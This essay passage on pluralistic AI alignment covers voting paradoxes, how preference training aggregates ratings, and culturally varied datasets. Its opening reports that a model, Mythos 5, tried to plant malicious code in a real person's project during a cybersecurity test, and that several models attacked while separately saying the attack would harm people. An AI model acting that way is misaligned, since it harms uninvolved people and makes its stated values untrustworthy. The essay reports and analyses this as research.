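Even a model that knows what people value and what it should do may not act accordingly. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a software project during a cybersecurity test that July. The project was run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

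The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often went ahead with the attack even though, when asked separately about the same circumstances, it said the attack would harm real people. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently did the same, including models from OpenAI. The size of this gap between the models' answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

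Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about the training needed to confirm this, and their tests covered only cybersecurity.

Claim B is mostly about what a model knows, so the finding limits what even complete success would achieve. A model could learn from the writing of every culture that attacking a stranger is wrong, say so correctly in every language, and still attack one when a task was going badly. Neither the usual survey-based measures of cultural alignment nor the written choices in *Alignment Pretraining* would detect this.

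### Does work on value pluralism neglect safety?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has noticed a related omission in the research most focused on human diversity. This work, known by names such as collective, democratic and pluralistic alignment, aims to build AI that serves people whose values differ. In a talk called *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) said that when one reads these papers, "there is not much concern about safety questions". The papers are about how to include many people's perspectives, with little on whether the resulting system would be safe.

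Kasirzadeh mainly complained that few of the papers draw on any theory of pluralism. The developers have to decide what counts as a value, which people to ask, whether to collect preferences or principles, and how to combine the results. They also need some view of what makes those decisions legitimate, but Kasirzadeh found that they often left it unstated and gave little reason for choosing one approach over another. Kasirzadeh calls the danger "pluralistic washing", in which a project adds some general perspectives without engaging with the hard questions.

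The pluralists' arguments only partly answer the point about safety. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) argues that pluralism lets people customise AI systems, may make it easier to trace a decision to its source, and reflects a value that many societies hold. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and argues that alignment can't be treated as a single thing, because training on average preferences erases legitimate differences between groups. If so, a system can be well aligned for most people and badly aligned for a minority, and whether it is safe depends partly on whose values it follows. This is a fair point about what "aligned" means, but recognising more groups doesn't stop a system from pursuing a goal nobody intended, which is dangerous to every group.

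A better answer starts from the coin experiment. Developers worry that a model will learn a substitute for the intended goal, which is hardest to notice when the training cases and raters are all alike. Varied people supply cases in which the substitute and the goal call for different behavior. The *Roadmap* also observes that standard methods treat disagreement between raters as noise, when it contains information. A system could use that disagreement as a warning that a confident guess about people's values is likely to be wrong, and that it should ask before doing anything irreversible.

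Alignment research can also neglect human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed the most-cited papers on alignment to find out what theory of value they rely on. The reviewers first assumed that papers about "value alignment" would engage with human values, but later had to add a question about whether each paper defined or discussed them at all.

Researchers could test whether pluralism improves safety. They could train one agent on the majority's ratings and another on the full range of ratings, give both the same long tasks, and count how often each agent, without checking first, takes a step that a sizeable minority of raters would call harmful. The count should be based on what the agents do rather than what they say about it afterwards, because Mythos 5 would have passed many tests that relied on what it said.

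## Why conflicting values need a rule for combining them

The second main objection to the diversity argument is that each community that joins may bring values that conflict with the others', and something other than diversity has to settle the conflicts. Hong and Page's solvers avoided this problem because they shared a value function. People who don't share one need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. For example, a developer who wants an AI agent to stop when a sizeable minority would object has to decide how large "sizeable" is. The raters' answers can't settle this, however many countries the raters come from.

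### The same rankings, two winners

Suppose five communities use a hospital chatbot that talks with patients about serious illness. When test results are bad, it could follow one of three policies:

- A: tell the patient.
- B: ask the patient who should hear the news first.
- C: tell the family first.

Three communities rank these A, B, C. The other two rank them B, C, A, because they think it cruel to give such news to someone who hasn't asked for it. The hospital could compare the policies in pairs and let the majority decide. A then beats B by three communities to two, and beats C by the same margin, so A wins. Or it could give each policy 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third:

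| Policy | Points from the three communities | Points from the two communities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Now B wins, though the rankings are the same and both calculations are correct. Majority comparison gives most communities their first choice and the rest their last, while points favour B, which no community ranks last.

Which result is fairer depends partly on how much worse a second choice is than a first, which the rankings don't show. If a first place is worth 1, a second *s* and a third 0, A scores 3 and B scores 2 + 3*s*, so B wins whenever *s* is more than a third. Someone has to choose *s*, and in the usual points system it is a half.

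Someone also has to decide whether to count communities or people. Suppose that each of the two communities that dislike A has twice as many members as each of the other three. Then four sevenths of the people prefer B to A, and if the hospital counts people, B wins under either rule.

More data of the same kind would not help, since three thousand communities against two thousand is the same split as three against two. But all five communities prefer B to C, so no sensible rule would pick C. A developer who had consulted only the first three communities would not have learned that anyone objected to A.

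### When majorities go round in circles

Sometimes majority comparison produces no winner at all. Suppose there are only three communities, with these rankings:

| Community | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Community 3 likes B least because a patient who hears the question will guess that the news is bad without learning what it is. Two communities prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy the hospital adopts, a majority would rather have a different one. Adding up points doesn't settle the choice either, because each policy gets three.

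A committee could still reach a decision by voting on two policies and then voting between the winner and the third, but whoever set the order would control the result. If the committee starts with A against B, C wins the final vote. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins.

Such cycles require disagreement. If three communities each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle, or about 6%. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that cycles can't occur among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, in either direction. Here the line would run from telling the patient to telling the family, with B in the middle. Community 3 doesn't meet this condition, because it prefers both ends to the middle.

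People who see a choice in the same terms are more likely to share such a line. So differences in how people represent a problem help a group search for solutions, but may make it harder for the group to vote on those solutions.

Another economist, Kenneth Arrow, proved in 1950 that the trouble isn't confined to majority voting. Suppose that two or more voters may rank three or more options in any order. In its usual modern form, Arrow's theorem concerns four things one might want from a rule that combines their rankings:

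- It always produces a consistent group ranking, without cycles.
- If every voter ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

No rule can meet all four conditions. Majority comparison fails the first, and awarding points fails the third, as the five communities show. If the hospital drops C from the list and gives 1 point for a first place and 0 for a second, A beats B by 3 points to 2. B won when C was on the list, and removing C makes it lose, even though everyone liked C less than B and nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

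The theorem applies only to rankings, and it doesn't show that all rules are equally bad or that people with different values can never agree. If the hospital could measure how strongly each community felt, on a scale that meant the same thing everywhere, it could add up the strengths and the theorem would no longer apply. But it would first have to judge how much distress in one community equals a given amount in another, and whether adding up strengths of feeling is the right way to treat people.

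### The rule inside preference training

Training a model on preference ratings involves a voting rule, though the developer may not think of it that way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the model can't see, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, which gives each answer points based on its place in each rater's ranking. The model usually can't see who the raters are, because developers pool the ratings anonymously.

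A short proof appears in a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Let σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) be the scoring model's predicted chance, from the gap between their scores, that a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *z*. Training adjusts the scores until, for every answer *y*,

average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = average over *z* of the share of raters who prefer *y* to *z*

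The left side increases with *r*(*y*), so an answer that wins more of its comparisons on average gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score.

Suppose the hospital trains its chatbot on ratings from equal numbers of people in the five communities. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. If we fix A's score at 0, the best fit gives B a score of 0.31 and C −1.24. The scoring model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A. Collecting more ratings would not correct this, because one score per answer can't reproduce all three comparisons at once.

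The next stage of training can turn a small lead into a large one. In the ideal case, the trained model gives an answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(*βr*)

where *β* sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the original model gave A and B equally often and *β* is 10, the trained model gives B about 21 times as often as A.

Small, routine choices about how to clean the data can reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace split ratings with the majority's choice before training, because they regard the other ratings as noise. Training then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two and B wins one, so the chatbot would tell patients directly.

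The result also depends on which answers the raters see. Suppose the developer draws pairs of answers at random from a model's output, and raters split evenly between two versions of the same answer. B then scores higher than A only if more than a fifth of the answers recommend C. If the model rarely suggested telling the family first, A would therefore score higher than B. Halpern and colleagues discuss the related problem that a model may express one answer in many slightly different ways, so the number of paraphrases affects the scores.

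Raters can also exploit the rule. If the three communities that prefer A falsely ranked B last, A would win with 6 points, while C would get 5 and B 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence a model have an incentive to misreport in this way. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, any rule for picking one winner, not just one based on points, sometimes rewards a false ranking unless one voter always gets their way.

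A points rule still seems reasonable for a hospital, because it favours answers that most people find acceptable. Critics reply that it also favours bland answers, and a developer might want a different rule for a model that writes poems.

### How far the result can fall short

Neither point totals nor majority votes account for how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their ratings teaches the assistant to mention the grants less. This slightly improves the advice for most users and badly harms the students who can't afford college without a grant.

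Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the assistant mentions the grants and 20% gain 50. Mentioning them brings an average gain of 9.2 units, but four in five users vote for the answer that leaves them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. They also warn that simply giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because it would cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

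Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how large the loss can be. They give each user a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer, and define a method's distortion as

(highest average benefit any model could achieve) / (average benefit the method achieves)

in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. Users choose between answers somewhat randomly, and a number *β* describes how reliably they pick the one that benefits them more. (This is a different *β* from the one above.) If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

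(*β*/2) × (1 + e^−*β*)/(1 − e^−*β*)

At *β* = 5 this is about 2.5, so for some populations every method achieves only about 40% of the possible benefit.

In the proof's example, a small group has a lot at stake. These 2.5% of users get a benefit of 1 from answer *a* and nothing from any other answer. The rest get 0.01 from every answer except *a*, which gives them nothing. The small group chooses *a* 99% of the time, while the rest are nearly indifferent and choose against it only 51% of the time. These tendencies cancel out, so every comparison comes out at 50–50, and the data don't show that *a* has an average benefit about 2.5 times that of any other answer.

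Standard preference training can do much worse than this limit, partly because developers keep the model close to its original behaviour. In one of Gölz and colleagues' examples, most users like *c* best, get a little from *a* and get nothing from *b*, while a tiny minority wants only *b*. Nearly all the comparisons are against *c*, which the original model almost never produces. The minority's comparisons give *b* a slightly better record against *c* than *a* has, so training moves the model to *b*, which only the minority wants. The method's errors therefore don't always favour the majority.

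An alternative called Nash learning never does worse than the limit. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose an answer, and a randomly chosen rater picks the one they prefer. It then uses the strategy that no opponent can beat on average. With the five communities, it would choose A, which wins every majority contest. With the three communities whose preferences form a cycle, it would choose each policy a third of the time, so chance would decide what happened to a patient.

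Researchers are also changing the scoring model. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a method that can handle majority cycles. Its rankings contradict unanimous or majority preferences less often than those from standard training. But choosing a method also means choosing a standard that doesn't come from the ratings. A developer who adopts this method has decided that majorities should prevail, while one who adopts Nash learning for its low distortion has accepted average benefit as the standard.

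### Treating disagreement as a warning

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried to preserve the disagreement, using a method that learns a range of scores for each answer instead of one score. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but gave the model no labels showing which standard each rater had used. They then counted how often each scoring model rated a harmful answer above a safe one when a user tried to trick the AI into breaking its rules.

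| Ratings used | Method | Preferred the harmful answer (%) | Agreed with people about helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | Standard | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both | Range of scores, using the average | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Both | Range of scores, using the low end | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. Learning the range alone did not help. This result supports the idea that an AI could treat disagreement as a reason for caution, though the conflict here was between two instructions to raters, not between cultures.

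Caution is also a rule for combining values. In the hospital example, applying it would mean judging A by the two communities that like it least, and probably choosing B. This gives objectors something close to a veto, which seems right when the harm is serious, but much less so when they object to women working as doctors.

### What people get to choose from

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that raters often don't see the answers they care about, although the results so far assume that they do. The study surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had prepared to express different values. For example, when someone mentions a loss, one answer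 might offer the support of their faith and another might say that healing takes time.

The analysis used two dimensions that account for much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from security to self-expression. In all five countries, people's choices were spread across every combination. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests freely in English, and almost all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive sides. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the models' lowest scores on both dimensions.

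Some of the spread among people must be chance, since each person's score on a dimension came from at most about seven choices. The models' answers also went through an AI judge that was 80 to 91% accurate on labelled examples. But random error would not make all 21 models lean the same way. That lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-minded answers.

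This matters for training because developers usually ask raters to choose among answers that models have written. In a typical set of four answers, a traditional answer appeared only 15% of the time. Four common ways of adapting a model could not reliably teach it these values from such data, even with PRISM, which Zhang and colleagues consider the most diverse earlier dataset. People from many countries rated PRISM's answers, but they could not choose answers they were not shown.

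When Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", a traditional answer appeared in 60% of sets, and answers that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%. All four methods then learned the values better, and answers from one model prompted this way were more useful than ordinary samples from all 21 models. The models could evidently already produce answers reflecting these values but did not do so by default. The researchers used the technique to collect 233,319 comparisons for a public dataset, Community Alignment.

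This supports collecting varied feedback. It also raises a caution for claim B, because more varied raters add little if the answers they rate are all alike. But better data on people's preferences also reveal more conflict. People within each country disagreed widely, so a developer could not avoid the conflict by building separate models for Brazil and India.

### Whose ratings, and what happens to disagreement

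In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of raters changes a model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Each person rated five answers, and each answer had about three raters. Raters gave different scores in about 85% of cases. Men rated the same answers as less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did.

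The researchers then trained seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from different groups, and found small but statistically clear differences. Models trained on women's ratings produced text that was 0.035 less toxic on the study's scale than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white people's ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on black people's.

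The handling of disagreement made a larger difference. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and compared each trained model with the original:

| How the developer handles disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Use the average rating | −0.229 |
| Use the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's score | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

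The amount of data may explain part of this. Only about 15% of answers had unanimous ratings, so the last model probably had little to learn from. The amount of data is a less convincing explanation for the gap between averaging and majority voting, because both leave at most one rating per answer. Averaging preserves some of a dissenter's opinion, which a majority vote discards.

Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods make models safer. Their results support this more clearly for keeping dissenting ratings than for including more groups. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers, so the study measured progress towards one fixed standard. By that standard, a developer would do better to use only women's ratings. Anyone who still wants to count men's ratings needs a reason other than the toxicity score, such as that men will use the model too.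 All the prompts concerned gender, and the raters came from only two countries.

Other researchers have focused on supplying the data. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used AI models to turn survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 examples of a request with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training a model on one country's examples brought it closer to that country's scores on a separate measure of culture, with up to 27.7% less error than strong alternatives. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' answers more typical of their countries' values.

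The dataset does not specify how to resolve conflicts. Agarwal and colleagues write that they "do not argue for a specific operationalization" of a model with plural values, and they mention a single global model and separate versions for each country as possibilities. In their experiments, they trained one version per country. This avoids conflict between countries, but each version still has to combine the answers of 100 people who disagree.

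### Offering a range, adapting to the user, or matching a population

Supporters of pluralistic alignment reply that an AI doesn't always have to give everyone the same answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes several alternatives.

The AI could offer a range of answers. If a doctor asks for advice, the hospital's chatbot could explain all three policies and who favours each. The *Roadmap* calls this Overton pluralism, after a term for the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do this. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise their answers.

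The model should include only "reasonable" answers, which the *Roadmap* defines as those with suggestive evidence or the agreement of "significant swaths" of the population. A developer has to decide what share of the population counts as significant. If a policy must be the first choice of half the communities, only A qualifies. If a third is enough, B does too, and C qualifies only if second choices count. The *Roadmap* acknowledges that a badly drawn range can create false balance. A range of answers also doesn't help when the AI has to act, since a chatbot that lists the three policies to a patient has already revealed that the news is bad.

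The AI could also adapt to its user. A patient who wants the family told first could say so in advance. Where people's choices affect only themselves, this may remove the conflict, and it is probably the best of these replies for most everyday requests. It works less well when a patient and a daughter want different things from the same chatbot. The developer then has to decide whose instructions count and which instructions nobody may give. The *Roadmap* mentions hate speech as something developers may want to disallow.

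Adapting to a culture instead of a person risks stereotyping. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, studied more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. People's general answers about values only weakly predicted their priorities in particular situations, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another. If a chatbot's only information about a patient was that they were Japanese, it would therefore have little basis for deciding how to deliver the diagnosis.

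The AI could also match a population by giving each answer as often as people in that population would. The hospital's chatbot would follow A for a random 60% of patients and B for the other 40%. Matching is useful for simulating a survey, but it is an odd way to decide a patient's care. It also reproduces common opinions even when they are harmful, as the *Roadmap* concedes. And it is hard to achieve, since the survey training described in *Aligned but Flattened* made models' answers far more uniform than people's.

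Matching needs a target population, and the *Roadmap* asks who that would be for a general system such as ChatGPT. If every person counts equally, India has thousands of times more influence than Iceland, but if every country counts equally, an Icelander has thousands of times more influence than an Indian. The choice of people also matters within a culture. Yao and colleagues found that estimates of a community's values shifted when they included only certain subgroups.

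### Fair procedures and public deliberation

If no rule is correct in itself, perhaps people can accept a result because of how they reached it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* looks for principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their moral differences. *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), by the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling, develops this idea, arguing that AI should follow principles produced by fair processes. They think instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless are incomplete, and that relying on them fails to take seriously the need to justify an AI's conduct to the people it affects.

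This seems a better basis for authority than an accident of data cleaning. But people disagree about fairness as well. One test, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their position in society. Someone who didn't know which of the five communities they belonged to would have a 60% chance of their first choice and a 40% chance of their last under policy A, and a 40% chance of their first choice and a 60% chance of their second under B. If they wanted the highest expected benefit, they should choose B whenever a second choice is worth more than a third of a first. This is the same condition as under the points system, so they would still need to decide what a second choice is worth. But Rawls thought people should guard against the worst outcome, which favours B whatever a second choice is worth.

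*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also bases an AI's standards on agreement among the people affected, and it acknowledges that they may fail to agree. It argues that people will find it much easier to agree on norms than on a ranking of all possible outcomes, and that they have reason to negotiate, at least to avoid the worst outcomes. This is plausible, because the five communities might never agree on how bad it is to learn a diagnosis alone but could still agree that a chatbot must never lie about one. But if the talks fail on the remaining questions, the hospital needs a default, and whichever community benefits from it has less reason to compromise.

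Public deliberation could make failure less likely. Participants may discover a policy that nobody had listed, such as asking all patients on admission how they would like to receive bad news. They may also come to agree on what the choice is about, which makes majority cycles less likely even if they still prefer different policies.

Organisers of a deliberation still have to decide who takes part. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that the usual training techniques leave this open. A developer can derive a written list of principles from expert theories or ask everyone affected to determine it, and the same choice arises for preference ratings. The paper also mentions mixed arrangements in which experts add reasons that the public has missed, or veto some of the public's reasons. The organisers must then decide how much power the experts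 have, and whether a patient's relatives count as affected.

Public participation doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. *LIVS* (2025) describes a dataset of local people's preferences about images of public spaces, and a model for urban planning trained on it. About half the comparisons remained neutral, and the study concludes that "no single, static alignment fully resolves all local conflicts". Halpern and colleagues note that even with a written set of principles, someone has to decide what happens when two of them clash.

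The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more pessimistic about current techniques. According to MINT's summary of *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), they argue that when reasonable people disagree, crowdsourcing, preference training and written principles provide neither enough reason to think a controversial answer is right nor enough political legitimacy to impose it. A public process with real authority might supply that legitimacy, but its authority would come from the reasons people have to accept it, and the diversity of its participants is only one such reason.

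### A floor of human rights

A more modest proposal is to leave most conflicts open but rule out some results in advance. The hospital could let communities choose among A, B and C while forbidding any policy that denied treatment to women. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, is an obvious source for such limits. They would also reduce the damage that any aggregation rule could do, because a majority could not vote away a minority's basic rights.

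Developers would have to make sure models respected the floor. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* tested eleven models on 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right for another goal, such as public safety. The researchers translated each scenario from English into seven other languages and scored the models' written answers from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

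Most models endorsed restrictions on rights more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, a very old model and the most extreme case, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The models also endorsed restrictions on economic, social and cultural rights, such as the right to education, more readily than restrictions on political and civil rights. They endorsed more restrictions during natural disasters than during civil unrest. Prompting a model to defend government authority raised its scores considerably.

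The translations came from software and another AI model scored the answers, so small differences between languages may mean little. Not every endorsement is an error either, since a government may be right to close roads during a flood. But a floor fails to protect rights if it changes with the language of the question or the role a user assigns the model. This makes it hard to have both adaptable models and fixed rights, because the developer has to make a model follow its users on most questions and ignore them on a few.

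Even a consistent model would need guidance on how to balance rights. The study notes that the Declaration's articles can conflict, as when freedom of expression threatens privacy or freedom of movement threatens public health. In the hospital, a patient's claim to know the diagnosis may conflict with a claim to privacy from the family, and with the view that a family should bear bad news together. Policies based on each of these might all meet the floor, and the hospital would still have to choose among them.

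Wider participation could give a floor of basic rights more authority. In 1948, 48 states voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and eight abstained, while much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. A new declaration drafted by all of today's states and by Indigenous peoples might contain different rights, and more people might regard it as theirs. Its drafters would still have to decide which right takes priority when two conflict, and how many objections should keep a right off the list.
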